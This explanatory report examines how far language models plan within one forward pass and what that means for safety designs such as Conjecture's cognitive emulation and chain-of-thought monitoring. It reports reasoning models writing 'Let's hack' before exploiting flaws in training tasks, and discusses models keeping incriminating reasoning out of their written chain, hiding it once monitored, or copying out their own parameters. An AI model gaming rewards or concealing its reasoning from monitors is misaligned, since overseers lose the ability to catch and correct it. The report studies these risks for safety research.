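# What language model planning horizons imply for safety designs based on imitating human reasoning

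## What a language model does in one step, and what a planning horizon is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a job by itself. Because these models use ordinary language, some researchers have proposed making AI safe by having it reason as people do, in small written stages that a person can follow. One such design is cognitive emulation, which the company Conjecture put forward in 2023. These designs depend on how much the network works out between one written word and the next. If it can settle on a word well before writing it, or solve a hard problem without writing anything, then someone reading the text will miss part of the reasoning.

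A language model plans ahead when its internal state already represents a later word or idea and that representation influences the word it is producing now. Its planning horizon is the distance in the text from the current word to the furthest such word or idea.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small model that anyone can run, released by Google, has 26 layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a new list from the old one. Part of this computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions; the rest works on each position separately. The resulting numbers are the network's activations, and the full list at one position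 after one layer is a hidden state. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) writes the hidden state at layer ℓ and position i as h<sub>ℓ,i</sub>. The whole process can be pictured as a grid of layers by positions, and when researchers say where a plan is, they mean a place on that grid.

After the final layer, the network converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This run from input to next token is called a forward pass, and in this report "step" means one forward pass. The next step takes the whole sequence, including the new token, as its input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the repeated steps as one large circuit, with a readable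 token connecting each step to the next.

An example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) shows why the output of one step may have to depend on a word that comes later. The input is "Someone who handles financial records is", and a good continuation is "an accountant". The network outputs "an" in one step and "accountant" in the next, but the right article depends on the noun, since "bookkeeper" would need "a". When the network outputs "an", the noun is not yet in the text. So unless the article is a lucky guess, the activations must already represent "accountant", or at least a noun that begins with a vowel sound. A guess would usually be "a", which is much more common. Hanna and Ameisen tested this and similar examples on the Qwen-3 family of models. The smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), output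 "a" every time. The 14-billion-parameter model output "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and chain of thought

Training sets the parameters. It starts with pretraining, in which developers run the network over a vast body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text roughly as people would. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the developers shift the parameters toward answers that score well. In the older practice, the scores reflected human preferences, so people had written or judged nearly all the data that drove training, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Newer "reasoning models" get much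 of their RL from tasks with a checkable outcome, where a correct final answer earns the reward regardless of how the model reached it.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers. Researchers first obtained it by prompting ordinary models to think out loud, which helped them solve more problems. Reasoning models write it because RL reinforces whatever text leads to correct answers. Training need not score the chain itself, so its wording could in principle drift away from normal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in early 2026 that people could still read the chain because pretraining still shaped it more than RL did, but they warned that a large increase in RL might change this.

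Writing helps because information cannot move back down through the layers within one step. It can only move up, and across from earlier positions to later ones. A result that forms in the top layers can re-enter at the bottom only as a token. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory because a calculation with more successive stages than the layers can hold has to pass through written text at some point.

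*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested this on small transformers, the network design behind nearly all leading models. The networks had to combine a row of elements from group theory, where each result depends on the one before. With a written chain, they reached perfect accuracy at every input length. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. A transformer has to write out a chain to solve such problems, but the theory behind the experiment does not require that a person could read the chain or that it be an accurate account of anything. The chain is usually in plain language because of pretraining.

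### Planning horizon, work per step and task horizon

None of this establishes how much can happen within a single step. The vocabulary here is confusing because people use "horizon" for several largely unrelated quantities.

In the accountant example, the planning horizon reaches one word past the word the network is producing. Hanna and Ameisen's general condition is that, given an input of *n* tokens, the network holds a representation that causes it to output a particular token at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1. "An" takes position *n* + 1 and "accountant" position *n* + 2, so *k* is 2. A model's horizon can vary with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much statistical information the activations over the prompt share with the activations at each later output token. For strings from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell quickly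 along the output. For path-finding problems, it persisted or even rose.

Work per step is the amount of reasoning that fits into one forward pass. One measure is how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model answers immediately. Another is computational depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation that runs without passing through something people can read, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that closely tracks the number of layers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) instead counts the stages of a plan that a model can find and carry out in a single pass. Models managed more stages than earlier work had suggested, but fewer than the 15 or more that even small networks can manage after training on a graded curriculum. This suggests that the models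 are limited more by what they have learned than by their architecture.

The task horizon applies to agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR's staff time skilled people on software tasks, fit a curve that relates an agent's success rate to those times, and find where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that was at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since they could be divided among a thousand workers.

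Task horizons have grown fast. A model's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has newer measurements. According to a news report on them, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

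An agent can have a long task horizon even if each step does very little reasoning. An agent doing an afternoon's worth of human work on a faulty program writes code, runs it, reads the error message and writes again, over thousands of tokens, each of which is fed back into the network as input. *Ceiling of a Task* shows the same effect in small transformers, which could not solve the problem in a single step but solved it at every length with a chain of steps. An agent's ability to finish a week's work therefore doesn't show whether any one of its steps does a minute's worth of reasoning.

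A model can also be able to compute a result in one step but fail to use it when choosing an earlier word. Another of Hanna and Ameisen's inputs reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the right continuation is "is 1". Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but some of their outputs read "there are 1 dog". In those outputs, the result of the subtraction did not determine the verb, which comes one token before the number.

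Rhyming is the reverse case, since a model can plan a word a whole line ahead with hardly any reasoning. Earlier work by Anthropic researchers found that when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already has the word "rabbit" active at the line break, before it begins the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) starts from this work.

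### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

To make claims like the one about "rabbit," researchers have to look inside the network. They can do this in two ways, which support quite different conclusions.

The first is probing, in which a researcher records activations from many runs and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the token eight places later. If the probe beats a suitable baseline, the activations contain that information. Ma and Rui probed three models on ordinary text and found that accuracy declined with distance, until at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than predictions from word frequencies alone. On rhyming couplets, however, a probe could often predict the rhyme word of the next line from the hidden state at the line break, although that word came eight tokens later on average.

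Hanna and Ameisen argue that a probe's ability to predict future tokens doesn't show that a model is planning, although several earlier papers called it planning. Their example is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Probes are also known to pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. In the couplets, attention may have copied the sound of the previous word to the line break without affecting what follows.

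Researchers can answer this objection with causal intervention, which means changing an activation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes. For the accountant example, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, each of which should ideally respond to a single concept. In the larger models, they found features for "accountant" that were active at the word "is", before either the article or the noun had appeared. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less probable. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the features had much effect on sentences that called for "a", which makes sense if the network outputs "a" by default.

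Hanna and Ameisen set a further condition for latent planning, which is planning that the network holds in its activations and does not write out. The representation must cause the later word and also shape the words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a network may well hold a representation of "Austin" that later produces "Austin", but this fails the further condition because the network would have written "is" anyway. A representation of "accountant" that leads the network to write "an" first meets it.

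The couplets show most clearly how far the two methods can diverge. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a run that was heading for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, up to 63% of the continuations then ended on the new rhyme (with only five pairs of prompts, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, even though the probe results at the line break were strong enough to suggest a plan there in all three models. Qwen and Llama instead drew on the rhyming word at the end of the first line throughout the second line.

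Interventions can also be inconclusive. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" when changing the activations disrupted the model so much that it produced nonsense, because the word would then have disappeared whether or not the model had planned it. And a null result at one place on the grid doesn't rule out a plan at another.

### The question in two parts

People also plan ahead when they speak, so planning within a step does not by itself make a model's reasoning unlike a human's. The first part of the question is which of the safety arguments still hold if models plan further ahead within a step than human speakers do, or plan differently. The second, practical part is whether anyone could measure a humanlike planning horizon and limit a model to it, and whether doing so would reduce capability or make oversight easier.

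A short planning horizon would not guarantee that a model does little reasoning in one step. If a model must answer a hard question with only "yes" or "no", it has no later words to plan for, so its reply satisfies any limit on the planning horizon. The step that produced the reply may still contain a lot of reasoning that nobody has read.

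## The safety argument from imitation, premise by premise

Conjecture, a London AI safety company founded in 2022, designed cognitive emulation to minimize unread reasoning of this kind. Its argument for the design relies on several assumptions, some of which other researchers have used to defend quite different designs. A model's planning horizon is relevant to only some of these assumptions.

### Cognitive emulation

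Conjecture's February 2023 blog post *Cognitive Emulation* introduced the proposal under the abbreviation CoEm. The company aimed to build systems whose abilities people can predict and limit. It considered this far simpler than building an aligned AI, meaning one whose own goals agree with what people want. A CoEm system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program that wins by a method no human uses would fail this standard.

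Conjecture wanted to emulate human thought processes, not copy the brain. The emulation could run on a neural network or an ordinary program, provided that its outputs and effects were the ones the human thought process would lead to, and that nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture called a breach of the second condition a leak. It compared its approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. Programmers must mark any section of code where they switch that protection off. A CoEm would likewise have labels on the parts that nobody understands.

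The post calls those parts "Magic", meaning computation that works although nobody knows how. Most of modern machine learning counts as Magic. Conjecture expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. This separates a CoEm from an uploaded human brain, another proposed route to safe AI. People might trust an upload because they trust the copying process, but the upload would still be a black box.

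According to a footnote, much human intuition is also Magic. This creates a difficulty that the post does not resolve, because a process can be humanlike without being understandable. One commenter, an amateur chess player, described looking only a few moves ahead and otherwise relying on an intuition about good positions that no one can explain. A faithful emulation of this player would contain a lot of Magic, so a system without Magic would have to play differently.

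Conjecture hoped to bound a system's capabilities by understanding how it works. Users of GPT-3, an early large language model, were still finding new abilities in it long after its release. Conjecture argued that builders who understood every part of a system could tell in advance whether its abilities stayed within the human range. They should want it to stay there because laws and other institutions assume that the people they govern have human abilities. The post's test is that replacing the humans in any scheme with CoEms should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. When a CoEm fails, it should by default fail in the ways people do. Conjecture meant to use CoEms to speed up research on aligning stronger systems, and accepted that its path to general AI would be slower than the usual one.

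People can direct their effort at almost any goal, as players do when they spend months cutting seconds off a video game record, and Conjecture expected a CoEm to be just as easy to direct. It also expected that builders could largely leave out emotions, values and desires. This is in tension with the replacement test, because institutions have no experience with people who lack these traits, so a CoEm without them would lose some of the familiarity that was supposed to make it safe.

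Conjecture withheld nearly all technical detail, saying that competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Three readers responded with *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, asking what the building blocks were and what would count as an experiment. They also questioned whether understanding a system is enough to predict what it will be able to do. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child can do now, but not what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. This objection is strongest against a system that keeps learning. It applies much less to a library of fixed components, although people could still combine the components in ways nobody had foreseen.

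### What Conjecture went on to build

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the design more concretely. In it, the company wrote that large language models use logic entirely unlike human thought, but it still planned to use them sparingly, as components trained for narrow, predictable tasks. The design avoids uncapped scaling, autonomous agents or swarms, big black boxes, and training a whole system end to end toward a goal. Instead, people would assemble libraries of human-level "macros" and stay involved while the macros ran.

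By February 2024 Conjecture was "all in on CoEm" (Leahy, 2024, *2 Years*). Connor Leahy, then the chief executive, described breaking cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks that hybrids of language models and ordinary software would carry out with perfect accuracy. He wrote that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if given ten simple tasks in order, it would do all ten every time. The post offers no test results to support this. Even perfectly accurate outputs would not show that a block produces them the way a person would, which the chess example requires.

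In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) reported that by that December they had a platform called Tactics, for running small programs that call language models, and a programming language called CTAC, which they described as an early proof of concept. Cognitive emulation itself was the last of five phases, though they said they had already done a fair amount of work on it. One of their inspirations was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs, or "skills", that later skills can reuse. GPT-4 acts on the game only through this code, which a person can check before, during or after a run.

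Voyager's library began with sensible skills, such as one for crafting a chest, but ended up with clumsy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour saw preventing this kind of sprawl as the key problem of their third phase. Even with a tidy library, the code shows what the system will do in the game but not how GPT-4 came to write it.

On its *Tactics* page, Conjecture called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promised customers they could review every step of the process. Each step is a stage in a workflow, and a single stage can involve hundreds of forward passes. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Its releases by the end of 2024 were tools for writing such programs, so the safety case for cognitive emulation has to be judged mainly as an argument.

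### Imitated deliberation, supervised process and readable reasoning

Conjecture did not claim to have invented these ideas, and named the researcher Paul Christiano and the research organization Ought among those who had proposed similar ones.

Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had worked for years on designs built from imitated human deliberation. In the best-known version, a person answers a hard question by giving smaller questions to assistants, which are models that imitate that person. The assistants can pass still smaller questions to further copies. Developers then train a new model to predict the whole group's answers, replace the assistants with it, and repeat the procedure. If the imitation is good enough each time, the final answer is the one the person would have reached after far more thought than anyone has time for. Christiano's reason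 for trusting the result is that the group uses human judgment whenever it divides a question or combines answers. He can't rely on the result staying within the human range, because he wanted it to exceed what one human can do.

Developers can reward a system for outcomes, such as whether its forecast came true, or they can divide the work into stages that people understand and supervise each stage. In 2022, Ought argued for supervising the process because the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to train on, and because a system optimized for a measured outcome may learn to raise the measure in ways that nobody wanted.

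The case for reading chains of thought requires less than either of these. In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organizations proposed adding a monitor to existing reasoning models. The monitor is an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of intended misbehavior. Developers could then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Reasoning models had already written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training tasks.

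Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons this might work. A model can do some tasks only by writing out a chain of thought, and it tends to write one on other tasks even when it doesn't need to. The tendency can disappear, for instance if a model learns that someone is monitoring its reasoning or if developers penalize long chains. The necessity is harder to get around, because the transformer needs the chain as working memory. The paper uses the term "externalized reasoning property" for this necessity combined with the claim that people can by default understand the chain. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own parameters out of a company unnoticed, probably require long planning. If so, some of that planning has to appear in the text.

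The paper acknowledges gaps in this reasoning. Some dangerous actions need little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. On a hard task, the written part of the reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. The paper also could not establish how much of the success of monitoring so far came from necessity and how much from habit. This matters because a safety case can rely on habit only as long as the habit lasts.

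Monitoring and process supervision can also conflict, although both depend on readable reasoning. A developer who rewards a model for reasoning that looks right may teach it to write what the supervisor likes, which makes the chain of thought a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out supervising the chain, because doing so might make models reason more safely. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment.

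### The shared argument

No one source states the whole argument that these proposals draw on. It can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The system's outputs match the outputs a human would produce.
2. Each step is humanlike, or at least small.
3. Steps combine only through text that people can read.
4. Therefore the system's capability is bounded, and people can oversee it by reading the text.

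A step in this argument has to be a forward pass, which is one run of the network. People usually check something larger, such as a sentence of reasoning or a stage in a workflow, but they can check written reasoning down to single tokens. The computation within a forward pass produces no text to read, so the premises about steps have to hold for a single forward pass.

The bound on capability and the possibility of oversight depend on different premises. A system whose outputs always match a human's cannot do more than a human, at least on any one question. Small steps give no such bound, because enough of them can add up to work that no person could do, and Christiano's scheme depends on this. Oversight needs small steps and readable connections between them, but not humanlike outputs. It also requires that the text mean what it seems to mean and that someone competent actually read it,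 two assumptions that the list leaves out. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could, despite its pretraining, give its tokens meanings that people cannot decode.

How much a planning horizon matters to premise 2 depends on whether a design requires each step to be humanlike or only small. If steps must be humanlike, a model breaks the premise when it chooses its rhyme word much earlier than a human poet would, or by a different method. The same model may satisfy the premise if steps only have to be small, because size here means the work per step, and planning a rhyme takes little work.

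Premise 1 is unaffected. Two models could write the same couplet even if one chose the rhyme at the line break and the other at the last word, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

Premise 3 allows an unwritten plan to persist across many steps. The only new thing one step passes to the next is a token, but the next step also processes the same earlier text with the same parameters, so the activations at earlier positions are the same as before. If the network formed a plan at the line break, that plan is available again at every later word of the line. A long chain of successive calculations does have to pass through text, and Korbak and colleagues rely only on that.

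### Designs that need matching outputs, a matching process or only small steps

In Christiano's imitated deliberation, each model takes the place of a person, and the scheme works if the model answers as that person would, by whatever means. Its weakness is that the answers also have to match on questions nobody tested, including some so far from the training data that no human answer exists for comparison. Developers who want grounds for confidence on those questions have to ask how the model produces its answers, because training a network to predict human text puts no limit on what it does internally.

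Cognitive emulation requires the system's process to match a human's, so it is the only one of these proposals for which a humanlike planning horizon could itself be a requirement. Whether it is depends on how fine the match must be. Conjecture asked only that the abstraction over a thought process hold, whatever happens underneath. If "write a rhyming couplet" is one building block, the moment at which the network picks the rhyme is an internal detail, and a nonhuman horizon is acceptable as long as it affects nothing outside the block. If the emulation is supposed to reproduce how a person gets from word to word, a nonhuman horizon means it has failed. The 2023 post doesn't specify how fine the match must be. Leahy's later account describes primitive blocks that people check for accuracy and then combine, which suggests a coarse match. A CoEm built that way would in practice rely more on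 small, checkable parts than on any likeness to human thought.

Small steps are enough for process supervision and chain-of-thought monitoring. Their supporters can accept that a forward pass is nothing like a human thought, provided that it cannot hold enough reasoning to do serious harm unnoticed. What counts as small therefore depends on the harm in question, and this threshold changes. Korbak and colleagues warn that as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. A design of this kind can become unsafe because the model improves, even with no change to its architecture and no visible change in how it writes.

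### Whether the human range is safe

If a system does stay within human limits, Conjecture's post adds, people can draw on long experience of building "systems that are broadly beneficial and safe" out of participants with human abilities. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written on AI safety, objected in the comments that people do not know how to build such systems, and that this is a major reason for the present danger. He wrote that corporations made up entirely of humans were racing to build AI, and that even organizations devoted to AI safety were pushing capabilities forward. Another commenter partly defended the post's claim, arguing that institutions do learn, if slowly, since food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times.

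Conjecture had already conceded part of this in the post's footnotes. It did not regard humans as inherently aligned, and did not expect human thinking to hold up under extreme conditions such as a hundred thousand years of self-improvement. It saw an advantage in human thinking because people know roughly under which conditions it works tolerably well, or at least keeps damage within acceptable limits. In another footnote, Conjecture wrote that CoEms would not prevent misuse, and that the proposal aims only to get from a situation where disaster is inevitable to one where people can avoid it.

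This is a reasonable answer to Dai if the alternative is a system about which nobody has any such experience. It supports the claim that humanlike systems are less dangerous than unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that they are safe. The experience is also limited to people who work at human speed and in human numbers. A reader of *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* asked whether a system with human-level ability that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the range of human capabilities. Under the original post, another commenter argued that a thousand such systems running at a thousand times human speed would be a different system with its own dangers. Even if each copy reasoned exactly as a person does and planned exactly as far ahead, keeping a CoEm in the human range would also require limits on its speed and on the number of copies.

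## Why learning to predict human text does not limit the work done in a step

Conjecture hoped to keep a system within the human range by building it from parts that people understand. Learning from human writing does not ensure that ordinary language models stay in that range, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, and predicting a text can take far more work than writing it.

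### The training loss

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage of real text. Its penalty, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits: a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth costs 3. Training lowers the average loss,

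L = −E[log₂ q(next token | text so far)],

where q is the network's probability and E is the average over the training text. Let p be the true probability with which human writers continue the text. Adding and subtracting log₂ p splits the loss in two:

L = −E[log₂ p] + E[log₂ (p/q)].

The first part is the entropy of human text, which is how unpredictable the text remains even to someone who knows the exact probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If writers continue a sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 75% and "coffee" 25% has an average loss of 1.21 bits, of which 0.21 is divergence.

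This split is standard. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which trains the same kind of network on particle physics data, derives it step by step, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) used it to estimate both parts from how loss falls as models grow. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lowest possible loss is the entropy, which depends only on the text. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is 2 to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

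Nobody knows how low the entropy of English is. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and took his results to mean that predictability levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four open models. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits curves of this kind and estimates that the loss eventually levels off at about 0.7 to 1.2 bits per character, with poetry the least predictable. These figures extrapolate from the performance of particular models, so they include those models' remaining errors. Until a model reaches the true entropy, it can still lower its loss by predicting better, and the formula for the loss has no term for how capable the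 writers were.

### Averaging over what the writer intends

Writers usually have some idea of where a sentence is going, so their next word depends on words they have not yet written. Call the writer's plan g. A reader can't see g, so the best possible prediction averages over the plans the writer might have:

p(next word | text) = Σ<sub>g</sub> p(g | text) · p(next word | g, text).

This is the law of total probability. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models text in a similar way, with a hidden context for each document that changes the probabilities of its words. For instance, a character ordering in a bar is unlikely to ask for a three-course menu. The hidden variable in this example is a setting rather than a plan, but the mathematics is the same.

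Suppose a poem has the line "He left the house in the wind and the rain", and the next line begins "and hurried to". The poet has one of two endings in mind, "catch the morning train" or "cover the ripened grain". The probabilities below are invented.

| Ending the poet has in mind | Probability of this ending | Probability that "catch" comes next | Probability that "cover" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
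| train | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| grain | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The best prediction gives "catch" a probability of 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.426 and "cover" a probability of 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.157. Suppose an earlier verse was about the harvest, which raises the probability of "grain" to 0.80. The probability of "catch" then falls to 0.136 and that of "cover" rises to 0.402, although the current line is unchanged. If the poet writes "cover", the loss is 1.31 bits for a model that has taken account of the harvest and 2.67 bits for one that hasn't. Training therefore rewards the network for estimating a word that is still three words away.

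The formula determines the best probabilities, but not how a network has to compute them. A network trained on enough couplets ending in "rain" might learn that "cover" is fairly common at this point without representing "grain". This is more plausible for stock rhymes than for rare ones. Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out which method it uses.

Averaging over possible plans is also different from having a plan. Once "cover" is written, the probability that the line will end in "grain" rises from 30% to 96%. A model that picks "cover" at random and then predicts well will finish a line that looks as if the ending had been planned. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points to the underlying asymmetry. Each token in human text has to fit the words before and after it, but when a model generates text, the later words adapt to the earlier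 ones. The pressure to anticipate later words therefore comes from the human text in training, where the ending is already fixed.

### Text that took more work than one step

Finished text doesn't show how long it took to write. A sentence may record an hour of thought or contain a date that the writer looked up. The network gets one step per token, with the same number of layers, however long the writer took.

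An essayist who works out the conclusion on the last page may go back and rewrite the opening to prepare for it. The finished opening then fits an ending that the essayist did not know when first drafting the essay. To predict this opening as well as possible, a network has to take into account possible endings that are pages away. Training on revised text can therefore reward a longer planning horizon than the writer needed.

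*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) builds a general argument from cases where text is harder to predict than to write. In one example, each line of a list on the internet gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The list's author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The network sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest, which is very hard if the primes are large. The primes add no entropy once the product is known, because only one pair fits. But a network that cannot factor at all still incurs a loss of roughly 29 bits on a ten-digit prime. All of that loss is divergence from the true distribution, so a better predictor would not incur it. Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to learn to do this factoring for primes of significant size.

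Yudkowsky's other cases are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. The writers only had to record these outcomes, but the network has to predict them. A rap verse may take a person an hour to write, while the network has to predict it on the fly. A network can also predict which mistake someone will make without being prone to it. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress playing a character less clever than she is.

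He concluded that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Christiano agreed that a GPT is best seen as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would write, or *by* predicting it. One can ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method works better, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take in writing. Christiano thought that each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected AI to transform the world well before models came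 near the limit, so the balance between the two methods would remain an empirical question. This matters for designs that depend on readable reasoning, because people can read only the steps that a model has copied into its text.

Christiano also doubted that we can infer much from the difficulty of the task. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

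Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that Yudkowsky's comparison with being human was wrong. A brain's work includes predicting its sensory input, and without a limit on resources that task is as hard as predicting the internet. What matters is how a system with limited resources divides them up. Running the same process that produces a person's systematic mistakes may be the way to predict them that takes the least computation, and doing so would make the network more humanlike. But a network would waste capacity trying to predict the person's random mistakes, which are as unpredictable as lottery numbers. Kulveit thought that limited resources could push a network either toward human ways of thinking or away from them.

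In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had been answering the specific argument that training an AI to imitate human text can't make it smarter than the text. He agreed that the human task, done perfectly, would be just as open-ended. A later reviewer of the post objected that its title is a claim about what GPTs are, but its examples only show what they are trained to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that prediction describes how training shaped the network, not the algorithm it learned, and that people are predictors in the same sense.

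Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds despite these replies. Learning from human text does not limit the work a network can do in a step, because training continues to reward better prediction beyond human ability. His examples do not show how much work any actual network does in a step, or that it thinks in a non-human way.

Networks also fail to learn some things that the loss rewards, sometimes including planning. In the usual form of training, the network always sees the true preceding text, even when its own prediction was wrong. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) found that this method fails to produce an accurate predictor on certain tasks. In the 2026 talk *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan described small artificial tasks that require looking far ahead. Networks trained to predict one token at a time failed to plan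 on these tasks, while networks trained to predict several tokens at once did well.

### People and models at the same prediction task

By 2022, small models were already better than people at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in text from web pages, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

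Part of the gap arose because software splits text into odd fragments. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, although this filter may also have removed rare names that models can predict and people can't.

A second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw passages with two candidate tokens, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They judged how likely each candidate was to be real, and the researchers used the ratios between these judgments to estimate the probability that people would have given the true token. By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because it covers only 120 passages, allows only 11 possible answers and penalizes people who are bad at stating probabilities. Some participants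 also found the scoring hard to understand.

The same people could write more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those that differ in ways no reader would care about. Some of the models' advantage may also come from wide knowledge, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* notes, and the models could still be poor planners. The result shows that training on human text can take a model past human skill at predicting it. It doesn't measure how much work the model does per step, and separate tests are needed to show whether models with lower perplexity also solve harder problems without written reasoning.

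### A chess model that outplays its sources

A model can also outdo the people it learned from in the quality of what it produces, which people care about more than its skill at prediction. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text records of human chess games from the site Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. The first two both reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not outperform the players it learned from.

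The networks outplayed their sources only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how the software chooses moves from the network's probabilities. At temperature 1, the software draws each move with the probability the network gives it. Lower temperatures favor the more probable moves, and near zero the software almost always picks the most probable one.

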